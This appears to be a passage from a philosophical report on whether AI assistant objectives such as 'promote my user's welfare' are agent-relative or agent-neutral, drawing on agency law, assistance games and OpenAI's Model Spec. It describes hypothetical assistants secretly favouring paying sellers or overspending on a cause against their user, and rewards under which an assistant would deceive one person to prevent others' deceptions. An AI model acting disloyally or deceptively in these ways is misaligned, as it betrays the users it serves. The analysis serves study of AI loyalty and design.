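The duty to rescue people is a more believable candidate for the bottom left cell. De Kenessey thinks that if you are drowning and I have a life preserver handy, I am obligated *to you* to throw it. Suppose Nina is drowning, and Fred and Hema are on the bank. We could state what each of them owes Nina in two ways:

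- O(x→Nina)[x rescues Nina]
- O(x→Nina)[someone rescues Nina]

Suppose Nina is in the water and Fred has a duty to her. What he owes her could be that he save her, which is agent-relative, or that she be saved, which is agent-neutral. If Hema throws much better than Fred, he should hand her the life preserver. The second version explains this directly, since it requires only that Nina get out of the water. On this reading, a duty can be owed to a particular person and still give everyone a common aim.

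Suppose that Fred stands and watches, and a lifeguard he hasn't noticed pulls Nina out. As with the manager and his assistant, someone else has brought about what Fred owed, so he has not broken his duty on the second version. Yet Nina could surely complain to him afterwards. Perhaps he also owed it to her to try, which would be an agent-relative duty because it concerns what he himself does. Or perhaps she resents only his indifference to whether she lived. Either way, the agent-neutral duty can't account for her whole complaint, but it still explains why Fred should have handed over the life preserver instead of throwing it badly himself.

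## Is "promote my user's welfare" agent-relative?

A developer who gives an AI assistant the objective "promote my user's welfare" may want it to have a certain goal, to owe something to its user, or both. The wording doesn't settle which, or whether two assistants with this objective share a goal. The philosophers who devised the tests for agent-relativity did not discuss AI assistants, so the six readings below, the examples and most of the verdicts are this report's extension of their work.

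We can treat an objective as a function f(a, w) that gives a number for how good outcome w is by the standard of the objective when assistant a holds it. If we keep a the same and vary w, we get that assistant's ranking of outcomes. The objective is agent-neutral if and only if all assistants have the same ranking, however we assign users to them. Otherwise, it is agent-relative.

The condition about assigning users matters because two assistants, K and L, may happen to serve the same person. If both work for Ana, they have the same goal, but they would have different goals if L worked for Ben.

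This check makes Parfit's idea of a common aim more precise and doesn't depend on where the word "my" appears in a sentence. But it covers only objectives that rank outcomes. To apply it to "never deceive my user", we would first need a ranking that reproduces the ban, and finding one raises the same problems as it does for any other constraint.

### Six readings

In this table, W(p, w) is the welfare of person p in outcome w, and every rule applies to every assistant a. "Bring about" is short for Hammerton's phrase "bring it about, to the greatest degree that x can, that".

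| Reading | Rule | f(a, w) |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | a must bring about [Ana fares as well as possible] | W(Ana, w) |
| Own user | a must bring about [(p)(if a serves p, p fares as well as possible)] | W(p, w), where p is whoever a serves in w |
| Fixed user | (p)(if a serves p, a must bring about [p fares as well as possible]) | W(p, w), where p is whoever a serves when it chooses |
| Everyone served | a must bring about [(b)(p)(if b serves p, b helps p)] | The number of assistants in w that help their own users |
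| Total | a must bring about [the users' total welfare is as great as possible] | The sum of W(p, w) for all users p |
| Owed | (p)(if a serves p, O(a→p)[p fares as well as possible]) | The same as for "fixed user" |

"Own user" and "fixed user" differ if an assistant can affect whom it serves. Suppose Ana's welfare is 40 and Cleo's is 90. Under "own user", K could raise its score from 40 to 90 by getting the developer to reassign it to Cleo, although nobody would be any better off. Under "fixed user", reassignment would not change K's score, which would still depend on Ana. This is the same loophole that let Fred escape his duty to Pia by signing away his parental rights, and moving the condition outside the brackets closes it again. "Total" has a similar loophole, since K could raise the total by signing up a contented stranger. To close it, we would have to fix the list of users at the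 time K chooses.

"Fixed user" has a different problem. Suppose K serves Ana on Monday and books her the last free appointment on Friday. On Tuesday the developer assigns K to Ben, who also wants that appointment. K now has reason to cancel Ana's booking and give the appointment to Ben. The objective is moment-relative as well as agent-relative, because K's goal depends on when it chooses. To avoid this, a developer could add a rule that assistants must honour what they arranged for earlier users.

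The four tests give these verdicts:

| Reading | Common aims | Free variable | Back-reference | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Own user | Relative | Relative | Relative | Relative |
| Fixed user | Relative | Relative, or neutral if serving is an enabler | Relative | Neutral if we allow that form, otherwise relative |
| Everyone served | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral if we state the reason in full | Neutral |
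| Total | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Owed | Relative | Relative, or neutral if serving is an enabler | Relative | Neutral if we allow that form, otherwise relative |

"Named person" is neutral for the same reason as rule (8), about the Supreme Leader.

The verdicts on "fixed user" are doubtful for the same reasons as those on the parental duty with its condition outside the brackets. Serving Ana could count as an enabler, as parenthood could, and no a appears in the brackets under the scope test. The function f gives a clearer verdict. It gives K and L different rankings whenever they serve different people, so the objective is agent-relative.

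The "owed" row has the same verdicts as the "fixed user" row because none of the tests depends on the arrow in O(a→p).

Buckland's article on deontological restrictions also gives an informal test. A rule is relative if it applies only to agents who stand in the right relation to an object of moral concern, such as a child, a promise or a project, and neutral if it applies to everyone, whatever their relations. "Promote my user's welfare" is relative by this test if a user is the right sort of object, since it applies only to assistants that have a user.

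He adds that a prohibition can inherit its relativity from an obligation. His example is a ban on lying to his girlfriend that applies only because she is his girlfriend and he has an obligation to be truthful to her. Similarly, if K must not lie to Ana because it has a special obligation to be truthful to its own user, the ban is relative. If the reason is that lying to anyone is wrong, the ban is neutral by his standard.

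### Exchanging the users

Swapping the users of two assistants separates loyalty to a named person from loyalty to whoever the user is. Suppose K serves Ana and L serves Ben, and the developer then swaps their users. Whether each assistant stays loyal to its original user or becomes loyal to its new one depends on how the developer worded its objective.

| Objectives | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
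|---|---|---|
| "Whoever you serve" in both assistants | K works for Ana, L for Ben | K works for Ben, L for Ana |
| "Ana" in K and "Ben" in L | K works for Ana, L for Ben | K works for Ana, L for Ben |
| "Ana" in both assistants | Both work for Ana | Both work for Ana |

Before the exchange, the assistants' behaviour didn't show whether their objectives all referred to "whoever you serve" or each named a different user. Afterwards, an assistant whose objective named Ana would be talking to Ben while still trying to help Ana, perhaps to Ben's detriment.

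Naming a different user in each assistant's objective gives K and L different goals, but each objective is still agent-neutral. If the developer copied K's objective into L, L would work for Ana as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the form of a principle from the question of whom it binds. A principle that binds only some people need not refer to them. "Promote Ana's welfare" is neutral in form, even though only K has it.

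To tell whether an objective is relative, we need to copy it into another assistant as well as exchange the users. Exchanging the users shows whether the objective follows a person or a role, and copying it shows whether the role depends on which assistant has the objective. Suppose K's objective is to promote the welfare of the holder of account 7. If Ana and Ben exchange accounts, K starts to work for Ben, just as it would if its objective were to promote the welfare of whoever it serves. But if the developer copied this objective into L, L would also work for the holder of account 7. The objective refers to a role instead of a name, but it is neutral because the role has the same holder whichever assistant we ask about.

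Suppose that K is the only assistant and Ana is its only user. While this holds, five of the readings give K the same ranking, by Ana's welfare. "Everyone served" differs slightly because it requires K to do the helping. K's behavior can't distinguish these five readings, because every test concerns what the objective would mean for some other assistant. Someone who has read the objective and knows how it would apply to a second assistant can still classify it.

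Replacing Ana with Ben would help only in part. If K kept working for Ana, its objective must name her. If K switched to Ben, its objective could be to promote the welfare of whoever it serves or the total welfare of all users, because Ben would now be the only user. To distinguish these, we need at least two users at the same time and a choice between benefiting one and benefiting the other.

### One choice with four options

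Suppose three assistants, K, L and M, serve Ana, Ben and Cleo respectively and share a limited amount of computing capacity, which K controls tonight. Ana wants help with her tax return. K could help her itself, or use the capacity to run a specialist assistant that is better at tax. It could also help Ben with an urgent visa application that L doesn't know how to handle. Or it could neglect Ana and leave the capacity to L and M, which would each use it to help their own user a little. Without the capacity, L and M can do nothing tonight.

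| What K does | Ana gains | Ben gains | Cleo gains | Total gain | Assistants that help their own users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps Ana itself | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Hands Ana to the specialist | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Helps Ben | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Leaves the capacity to L and M | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The next table shows what K should do on each reading. The last column gives K's choice if the developer swaps K's and L's users, so that K serves Ben and L serves Ana. Leaving the capacity to L and M would then give 2 each to Ana and Cleo.

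| Reading | If K serves Ana | If K serves Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Named person (Ana) | Hand Ana to the specialist | Hand Ana to the specialist |
| Own user, fixed user or owed | Hand Ana to the specialist | Help Ben |
| Everyone served | Leave the capacity to L and M | Leave the capacity to L and M |
| Total | Help Ben | Help Ben |

When the users change places, the answer changes only on the readings that depend on the agent *a*. An observer would need to see both choices to tell the readings apart, because the first doesn't separate "named person" from "own user" and the second doesn't separate "own user" from "total".

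"Everyone served" has the strangest result. It corresponds to rule (4), about parents in general, and requires K to neglect its own user so that more assistants can look after theirs. A developer who wrote "every user should have an assistant that looks after her" might not notice that Ana could be neglected as a result.

On none of the six readings should K help Ana itself. This is because "promote" puts no value on who does the promoting. In McNaughton and Rawling's terms, the objective on the "own user" reading is object-relative, since K is concerned with its own user, but it is not author-relative, since K need not be the one who helps her. To make K help Ana itself, the developer would need a different rule:

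(a)(a must bring about [(p)(if a serves p, a itself helps p as much as possible)])

Under this rule K should do the tax return, although Ana would gain 3 instead of 5. That seems perverse for a tax return. The rule would make more sense if Ana had told K things in confidence and didn't want a second assistant to see them. Even then, the developer might do better to give K a rule about confidentiality than to require it always to do the work itself.

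Handing Ana over is also more complicated than the table suggests, because the specialist has an objective too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as the entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request for its services. In its example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults an agent with medical knowledge. The person is the chatbot's user, but the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

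Suppose the tax specialist also has the objective "promote my user's welfare". On that definition its user is K, not Ana, so it should promote K's welfare, if K has any. If instead both assistants have the objective "promote Ana's welfare", the specialist should promote Ana's welfare no matter which assistant calls it. To get the same result with "my user", the developer would have to define the user as the person who started the chain of requests. An objective that depends on who holds it can therefore change meaning when one assistant passes a task to another.

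### The case for calling it agent-relative

If "my user" means whichever person each assistant serves, the case for calling the objective agent-relative is straightforward. K and L rank outcomes differently, and no rewording that leaves out the assistant could give both rankings. This is object relativity, which even Buckland accepts as genuine. Under his deletion check, if we change "Ana is K's user" to "Ana is a user", K has no more reason to help Ana than to help Ben. The objective gives L no reason to help Ana, even if L could help her as easily as K can.

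A relation can make a rule agent-relative even if it is temporary or arbitrary. Friendships can end, and a promise may last only until this evening. So "promote my user's welfare" is still agent-relative even though the developer created the relation by allocating users and could quickly change it. Someone could object that serving a user is too slight a relation to be compared with parenthood or friendship. That may matter to whether an assistant *should* favour its user, but it doesn't affect the form of the objective.

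A more serious objection is that the labels apply only to basic principles, and the developer may have chosen this objective as a means to something else. If so, we would have to classify the principle behind it instead.

### The case for calling it agent-neutral

Suppose each of the three assistants can give 3 units of welfare to its own user, whose habits it knows, but only 2 to another assistant's user. The total is 9 if they all look after their own users and 6 if they all help one another's users instead. A developer who cares only about the total would therefore tell each assistant to look after its own user, just as a hospital divides its patients among its doctors. "Promote my user's welfare" would be a practical rule for carrying out an agent-neutral aim.

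Whether this is K's *ultimate* aim depends on what K does when the rule and the aim conflict. In the earlier choice, K could give Ana 5 by handing her to the specialist, or give Ben 10. If K's ultimate aim is the total, it should help Ben. If K knows it could do twice as much for Ben and still helps Ana, the total isn't its ultimate aim, even if the developer intended it to be.

A defender of neutrality can answer that K may be a poor judge of how much it could help other people's users. Suppose K is right only a quarter of the time when it thinks it could give Ben 10, and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected gain is 2.5, less than the 5 that Ana would get, so K should stay with her even if it cares only about the total. This may well be a good reason to train assistants to be loyal, but it doesn't apply when K knows that it could give Ben 10, and those are the cases that distinguish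 the two aims.

There may also be no single answer to whose aim counts. The developer has a neutral aim, and K has its own objective. The developer's aim explains why K has that objective, but on the usual view we classify a theory by its basic principles, not by the explanation of why they hold. If "total" appears nowhere in K's objective, then K's objective is relative and the developer's is neutral. Parfit's two lawyers are in a similar position. A legal system may have them represent their own clients for the public good, but each still aims at the shortest sentence for his own client.

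The objective could also be neutral if it is based on "everyone served", the view that what matters is that users have assistants who look after them. K's help for Ana is then one instance of this. The objection is that K would have to neglect Ana for the sake of Ben and Cleo. Buckland argues that agent-neutral reasons don't require people to maximize or minimize anything, and he quotes Nagel's denial that neutrality automatically leads to "a species of utilitarianism". So K might have a neutral reason to want every user served without having to neglect Ana. But if K and L have equal reason to want Ana served, something else has to explain why K should give her priority tonight. The natural explanation is that she is K's user, which is a relative reason.

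A last argument for neutrality depends on what we count as an outcome. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces a puzzle about agent-relative theories to the assumption that moral value belongs to impersonal, "uncentred" states of affairs. An uncentred state is like a map of a town, and a centred one is like the same map with a "you are here" arrow. An agent-relative theory has to rank states differently for different people if value belongs only to uncentred states, but everyone can use one ranking if value belongs to centred states.

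*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends a theory of this kind, called "de se consequentialism" ("de se" is Latin for "about oneself"). The theory is meant to show that a consequentialism can include constraints and still be agent-neutral, because it assesses states from a first-personal point of view. On this view, K and L share a single aim, which is to be in a situation where the person they serve fares well. Our function f(a, w) already has this structure, since it gives a value to each pair of an assistant and an outcome. K and L use the same f and get different values only because each puts itself in place of a.

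This is a legitimate sense of "the same aim", but it is too broad for classifying objectives. As Buckland points out, egoists also share an aim in this sense, since each aims to maximize their own utility. If Ana and Ben both want the last appointment, K and L will compete for it although they have the same f. The usual labels are useful because they distinguish assistants that would compete in this way from assistants that would not, and a definition that makes both kinds neutral loses that distinction.

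### The case for a third, relational kind

An assistant's goal doesn't determine who it owes its help to, just as Fred would have the same aim whether he had promised Hema or Omar that he would teach Omar to swim. If Ana's sister signed her up, and the developer promised the sister that K would look after Ana, K may owe its help to the sister, although its goal is still that Ana fare as well as possible.

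A shopping example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) shows why this might matter. A platform secretly instructs the assistant that shops for its users to favour certain sellers, even when others are cheaper. The user still gets an item that fits her request, so she doesn't appear to be harmed. But under the principle of loyalty in agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, she is harmed because she doesn't get the full benefit of what the agent did for her. The paper notes that an AI agent seems able to gain benefits in secret, which a human agent is not allowed to do.

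Suppose Ana asks for headphones under $100, and the assistant buys a pair for $90 from a favoured seller when another seller had the same pair for $70. Ana would lose the same $20 if an honest assistant had overlooked the cheaper seller. A ranking by Ana's welfare therefore ranks the two outcomes equally, although the first assistant was disloyal to her and the second only made a mistake. Neither "own user" nor any of the neutral readings can represent this difference, because they evaluate only how well people fare.

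A duty owed to Ana also gives her a say that a goal about her welfare does not. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational assistants should act as fiduciaries, which means they would have to act in another person's interests, as a trustee does. It discusses a user who asks for tips on the best vape. An assistant with this duty might refuse because vaping is bad for the user's health. The paper treats this as a serious worry but holds that the assistant doesn't have to be overbearing.

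The difference between a goal and an owed duty may explain why it doesn't. If K's only goal is Ana's welfare, her request matters only insofar as granting it would affect her welfare. If K owes it to Ana to protect her health, she can release K from that duty, as Marvin could release Alfred from his promise, and K may then answer her question. She could not release K from a duty it owed to her sister. Users might not be able to waive some duties, such as a duty not to help them seriously harm themselves, and then Ana's consent would not be enough.

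These examples show that "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" leave out something important about the objective, but they don't show that there is a third category. A duty owed to Ana still has a content, and if that content is to promote the welfare of one's own user, it gives K and L different goals. Nagel classified constraints the same way. Buckland quotes his description of them as agent-relative reasons that depend on "the claims of others", so for Nagel a reason could come from someone's claim and still be agent-relative. K's objective can therefore be both agent-relative and owed to Ana, much as Fred's promise to Hema was.

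It is also unclear whether K itself owes Ana anything. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* says that the fiduciary standard need not literally apply to the assistant and can apply instead to the companies that design and deploy it. The duty would then be O(company→Ana)[K promotes Ana's welfare], and the company would use K to fulfill it.

The company could meet this duty by giving K the objective "promote the welfare of whoever you serve", which is relative, or "promote Ana's welfare", which is neutral. Either way, Ana would have the same complaint against the company if K let her down. The choice would matter to her only if the company later gave K a new user. K would then keep working for her if its objective named her, but under the relative objective it would stop, and the company would have to find her another assistant to meet its duty.

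## How existing AI designs and rules refer to the principal

Engineers, lawyers and AI companies have produced designs and rules that specify whom an AI system should serve. Some give every system the same goal, and others refer to each system's own principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. Many also forbid certain acts, which raises the question of whether a system should only avoid those acts itself or also try to make them rarer.

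### Assistance games

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a design called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now better known as an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment, and a single reward function scores them both. Only the person knows the function, so the machine starts with a range of guesses about it and revises them as it observes what the person does.

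Suppose Ana asks K to book her a flight to Rome. K thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she wants the cheapest flight and a 40 per cent chance that she wants the direct one. The right flight is worth 10 to both of them and the wrong one nothing, and asking a question reduces the reward by 1 because it takes up Ana's time. The expected reward is 6 if K books the cheapest flight without asking and 9 if K asks first. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) cites the 2016 design for the advantage that an agent uncertain about its principal's goals is more likely to ask for clarification.

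K and Ana share an aim because the same function scores them both. But if L plays the game with Ben, the two pairs' aims can conflict, so the general design is agent-relative. It resembles "promote my user's welfare" when "my user" means whoever the assistant serves, except that it concerns what the person wants, which may differ from her welfare.

If a developer copies K's objective into L, L will work for Ana if it receives K's estimate of what Ana wants, but for Ben if it receives only the method for finding out what its own partner wants. The method is agent-relative, but the goal K learns by using it is agent-neutral, because that goal concerns Ana whichever machine has it.

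The design is more complicated when one machine serves several people. Suppose K manages a car that Ana and Ben share, and both want it on Saturday. It is worth 4 to Ana and 6 to Ben. If K maximizes the sum of their rewards, it gives the car to Ben, and Ana no longer has the same aim as K. She could get the car by convincing K that it is worth 7 to her. When she was K's only partner, she had no reason to mislead it, since whatever lowered its score also lowered hers. Designers of games with several principals have to choose how to combine people's rewards and consider how people will respond to that choice.

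### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of AI alignment. A system is *directly aligned* if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others. It is *socially aligned* if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, "taking into account the welfare of everybody who is impacted by the system".

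In one example, Mark develops a recommendation model to maximize user engagement on a social network. He finds that it greatly increases political polarization but doesn't change course. The model is directly aligned because it does what he wants, but it is not socially aligned.

Direct alignment is an agent-relative standard, since a model that Mark operates and one that his competitor operates should have different goals. But the operator need not be the user. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls the system, and they acknowledge that these could be different parties. In the example, Mark is the operator, and the people who scroll through the recommendations are among those the system affects. A directly aligned assistant could therefore work against Ana, even though she is its user.

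Social alignment looks agent-neutral, but its definition mentions "the system", so we need to check whether this reference can be eliminated. Suppose society wants total welfare to be as high as possible. The people whom Mark's model can't affect are equally well off whatever it does, so including them adds the same amount to the total for every option. The model should therefore make the same choices whether it considers everybody or only the people it affects, so the reference is eliminable. Now suppose society wants the worst-off person to do as well as possible, and the model can't affect that person. All its options tie when it considers everybody, but one may be better than the others when it considers only the people it affects. The reference isn't eliminable under this standard, because two models that affect different people could have different goals.

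The phrase "society's goals" also doesn't specify which society, so a system might be socially aligned with one country at the expense of its neighbours. Korinek and Balwit think that full social alignment is unattainable in practice, and that at best we can rank some outcomes and leave others uncompared. Such a partial ranking can still be agent-neutral, but where it doesn't compare two outcomes, something else has to guide the system, and this could be the operator's own preference.

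### The duty of loyalty

American law already has a standard for people who act on behalf of others. According to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which Kolt treats as the most authoritative text on the subject, an agent must "act loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the agency relationship". As Kolt summarizes the duty, an agent may not:

- gain a material benefit from transactions made on the principal's behalf;
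- support an adverse party in such a transaction;
- compete with the principal or help the principal's competitors;
- use the principal's property or confidential information for the agent's own purposes or someone else's.

The duty of loyalty is agent-relative because "the principal" means each agent's own principal. The agent also owes the duty to that principal, who can consent to something that would otherwise be disloyal. It is narrower than "promote my user's welfare" because it covers only matters connected with the relationship. A travel agent who owes Ana loyalty doesn't have to do anything about her diet.

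The duty demands more than concern for the principal's welfare in another respect. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of someone who sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. This leaves the principal worse off, so an agent who cared only about the principal's welfare wouldn't do it either. But suppose two hotels offer Ana the same room at the same price, and her agent picks the one that secretly pays him a commission. He has broken the first prohibition even though Ana is no worse off.

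Kolt questions how well the law fits AI systems. Self-interest is the main reason human agents betray their principals, and he finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue interests of their own. AI agents can still fail their users, for example by using confidential information to produce personalized marketing. He observes that private companies develop the most advanced agents for profit, and that by default these agents don't show their users the single-minded loyalty the law expects.

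They may not be loyal to the company either. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350, although another vendor sells an identical model for $300, because the first vendor is committed to ending animal cruelty and the agent's training favours such commitments. The user has what she asked for and nobody has taken a commission, but she has paid $50 extra for a cause she didn't choose. Desai and Riedl consider this disloyal. Someone who cares about social alignment might be less troubled but could still object that the agent should have asked her.

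A rule that requires loyalty to the principal must also specify who the principal is. Desai and Riedl discuss an example from the February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. A developer instructs an assistant to help customers of a shop called Acme and steer them towards Acme's products. A customer asks for a competitor's product. In the reply that OpenAI approves, the assistant declines and offers to describe similar Acme products. Desai and Riedl argue that, in legal terms, such an assistant would be the shop's agent, not the customer's. A loyal agent of Acme should behave roughly this way, so the example is a problem only if the customer believes the assistant is working for her.

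Agency law also protects third parties, without making their welfare one of the agent's goals. According to *AI Agents and the Law*, an agent who doesn't disclose that he is acting for someone else can be liable to the seller as if he were the buyer. An agent who claims authority also guarantees that he has it. These rules let the seller judge whom she is dealing with. The paper mentions bots that reserve restaurant tables and resell them for a fee. To refuse these bots but still accept an AI agent booking for a regular customer, a restaurant needs to know whom each one is acting for. K can tell the restaurant that it is acting for Ana while still trying to get her the best table.

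Desai and Riedl propose that developers use the law as a list of harms to prevent, and add loyalty and disclosure to the usual training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They don't think courts should simply treat software as a legal agent, because they worry that companies would then blame their agents, as Air Canada did when it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under their proposal, a company could train K to behave loyally and still be responsible itself if K didn't.

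### Why a reward may leave out "don't do it yourself"

A developer who wants to train a system not to deceive people might give it a reward that falls whenever someone is deceived. Suppose a system trained this way, K, can stop another agent, L, from deceiving two people, but only by deceiving one person itself. The reward depends only on the number of deceptions, so to maximize it K must deceive the one person, just as rule (2) required Hema to kill one person to prevent two killings. No sensible reward that depends only on this number can express the prohibition "don't deceive people yourself".

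The outcome has to include who did the deceiving. Even this isn't enough, as a second choice shows. In it, the assistants change places, so L can prevent two deceptions by K only by committing one.

| Reward | K deceives one | K refrains and L deceives two | L deceives one | L refrains and K deceives two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for every deception | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| −10 for K's, −1 for L's | −10 | −2 | −1 | −20 |
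| −10 for the holder's own, −1 for anyone else's | −10 | −2 | −10 | −2 |

With the first reward, both assistants should deceive. With the second, K should refrain and L should deceive, because L has K's reward, which counts K's deceptions as the more serious ones. Both should refrain only with the third reward, which refers to whichever assistant holds it, just as the agent-relative rankings that some consequentialists use refer to each person's own killings.

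Developers may include this reference without noticing. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does, the score often depends partly on the system's own latest action. If a deceptive action lowers the score, each system is penalized only for its own deceptions. But training usually aims to maximize the total score over time, so K should still deceive one person today to avoid deceiving three tomorrow, just as rule (9) required Raskolnikov to kill now. A filter that blocks each deceptive act when K attempts it is closer to a constraint, because it applies regardless of what K will do later.

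As with Hema's killings, a penalty of 10 no longer stops K from deceiving once doing so could prevent eleven deceptions by others. A developer could avoid this with Dreier's method of ranking outcomes first by the agent's own violations. Korinek and Balwit point out that preferences with this structure, which economists call lexicographic, can't be expressed as a utility function, which assigns a single number to each outcome. That is true in general, but if there are finitely many outcomes, a large enough penalty gives the same ranking. Such a penalty may also make K avoid useful acts that carry a risk, as with the locked door.

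K might also have another agent deceive Ben. Kolt mentions AutoGPT, an early AI agent that can create other agents. If K created one to deceive Ben, and the record included only K's own messages, K's penalty would be no larger than for a deception by a stranger. The developer would have to count the acts of K's helpers as K's own.

Korinek and Balwit write that we can work out an agent's actions in a given environment from its goals, and infer its goals from its actions. But if K never gets a chance to prevent anyone else's deceptions, it will behave identically under all three rewards.

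### OpenAI's published rules

Instead of expressing everything as a reward, developers can write rules in ordinary language and train models to follow them. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists three goals for the company, one of which is to "Prevent our models from causing serious harm to users or others." OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that these goals are not direct instructions to the model. Benefiting humanity, in particular, is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

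OpenAI's models are supposed to follow what the company calls a chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its levels since September 2025 have been, from highest to lowest, Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. When instructions conflict, the model should prioritize the higher level. OpenAI last updated the document containing these rules on August 18, 2026, mainly to clarify how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. The notes don't list the order of authority among the changes.

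| Part of the rules | What it refers to | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit humanity | Everyone | Neutral, but a goal for OpenAI and not for its models |
| Prevent serious harm by "our models" | OpenAI's own models | Relative to OpenAI |
| Follow the chain of command | OpenAI by name, and the developer and user in each conversation | Relative |
| Hard rules, such as not helping to make a bomb | The model's own behaviour | Relative on the scope test, neutral on Nagel's |
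| Defaults, such as truthfulness | The model's own answers to its user | Relative, and partly like a duty owed to the user |

OpenAI's goal of preventing harm is agent-relative because it concerns harm caused by *its own* models. A company with the agent-neutral goal of minimizing harm from all AI models might accept a little more harm from its own models if this greatly reduced the harm from its competitors' models.

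The chain of command refers to users by role but to OpenAI by name. If Ana and Ben exchange assistants, each assistant should follow its new user's instructions. But if a competitor copied the rules verbatim, its models would still have to put OpenAI's instructions first.

Hard rules are those that neither users nor developers can override. OpenAI describes them as "mostly prohibitive" and says they require models to avoid behaviours that could contribute to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command. They limit the model's own conduct. Suppose K learns that L is helping someone make a bomb, and that K could stop this only by breaking into a computer system illegally. If K's goal were to minimize harm by OpenAI's models, it should presumably break in. Under the hard rules it should not, although it could still look for a lawful way to alert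 someone.

The company's goals and the model's rules are not completely separate. OpenAI says the three goals should help resolve ambiguity about how to apply the rules. A neutral goal can therefore influence what K does, but only where the rules are unclear. The word "contribute" also extends the prohibitions beyond what the model does directly, so K could hardly comply by asking a helper to explain how to make the bomb.

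*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the February 2025 revision, calls the spec's structure "a 5-level deontological chain of command". This is accurate in that the model should obey instructions even when disobeying might do more good. But the label leaves open whose interests the instructions serve, since a chain with the user at the top would be just as deontological.

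Defaults work more like duties owed to the user. By default the model should not be abusive, but if a user asks it to roast her, OpenAI generally wants it to do so. Truthfulness is also a default, which the user can change only by an explicit instruction. The user's power to release the model resembles Marvin's power to release Alfred from his promise. But only Marvin could release Alfred, whereas developers can also change many defaults, and their instructions rank above the user's. OpenAI has promised not to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity, but the promise covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT. A user of another company's product may therefore have a weaker claim to objective answers than she realizes.

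Truthfulness in this sense is also a rule about the model's own answers. It doesn't require K to correct every falsehood it finds, or to mislead Ana now so that she will believe fewer falsehoods later.

The rules give the user help and give everyone, including her, protection from serious harm, but they don't specify how much more a user's interests count than a stranger's. The difference between help and protection matters when the harm to others is indirect. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI approves an answer that sets out a plan and counts as a violation one that begins by asking for an ethical justification. An assistant designed to maximize everyone's welfare would have to consider the future smokers and might well refuse or try to dissuade the user, whereas OpenAI's rules leave the decision about whether to pursue the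 business to her.

The user doesn't get everything that would benefit her, either. Under the principles added in September 2025, a model acting on a user's behalf should stay within a scope, including costs, that she has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. OpenAI compares this to a consultant working under a contract. If K could save Ana $200 by cancelling her insurance, it would need her agreement first, even if it was sure she would be better off. An assistant whose only goal was her welfare would need to ask only if it was unsure what was best for her or expected her to mind.

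### How far behaviour follows the wording

Written rules are weak evidence of what a model will do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. Training can lag behind the document or teach something that conflicts with it. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. With its March 2026 post, OpenAI released a small set of test scenarios designed to cover as many of the rules as possible. It reports that its newer models comply better, but attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by more recent rules.

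Desai and Riedl cite two research reports from December 2024 in which experimenters gave language models conflicting instructions in extreme situations. The models sometimes sided with the system prompt, the text that a company adds before the user's request, against the user. A model that follows a chain of command would be expected to do this, but so would a model that follows whichever instruction it read first. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by changing the order of the instructions while keeping their labels.

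A bias towards the system prompt also doesn't show how a model treats its own user compared with other people. To measure that, experimenters could have a model allocate a limited resource, choosing between a small benefit for its user and a larger one for someone else's, and vary the sizes of the benefits. If the model helps its own user when she would gain 5 and the other person 10, but switches when the other person would gain 20, it gives its user's gains between two and four times as much weight as the other person's. The experimenters would then need to repeat the test with the two users swapped, in case the model only favoured one person's request over the other's.
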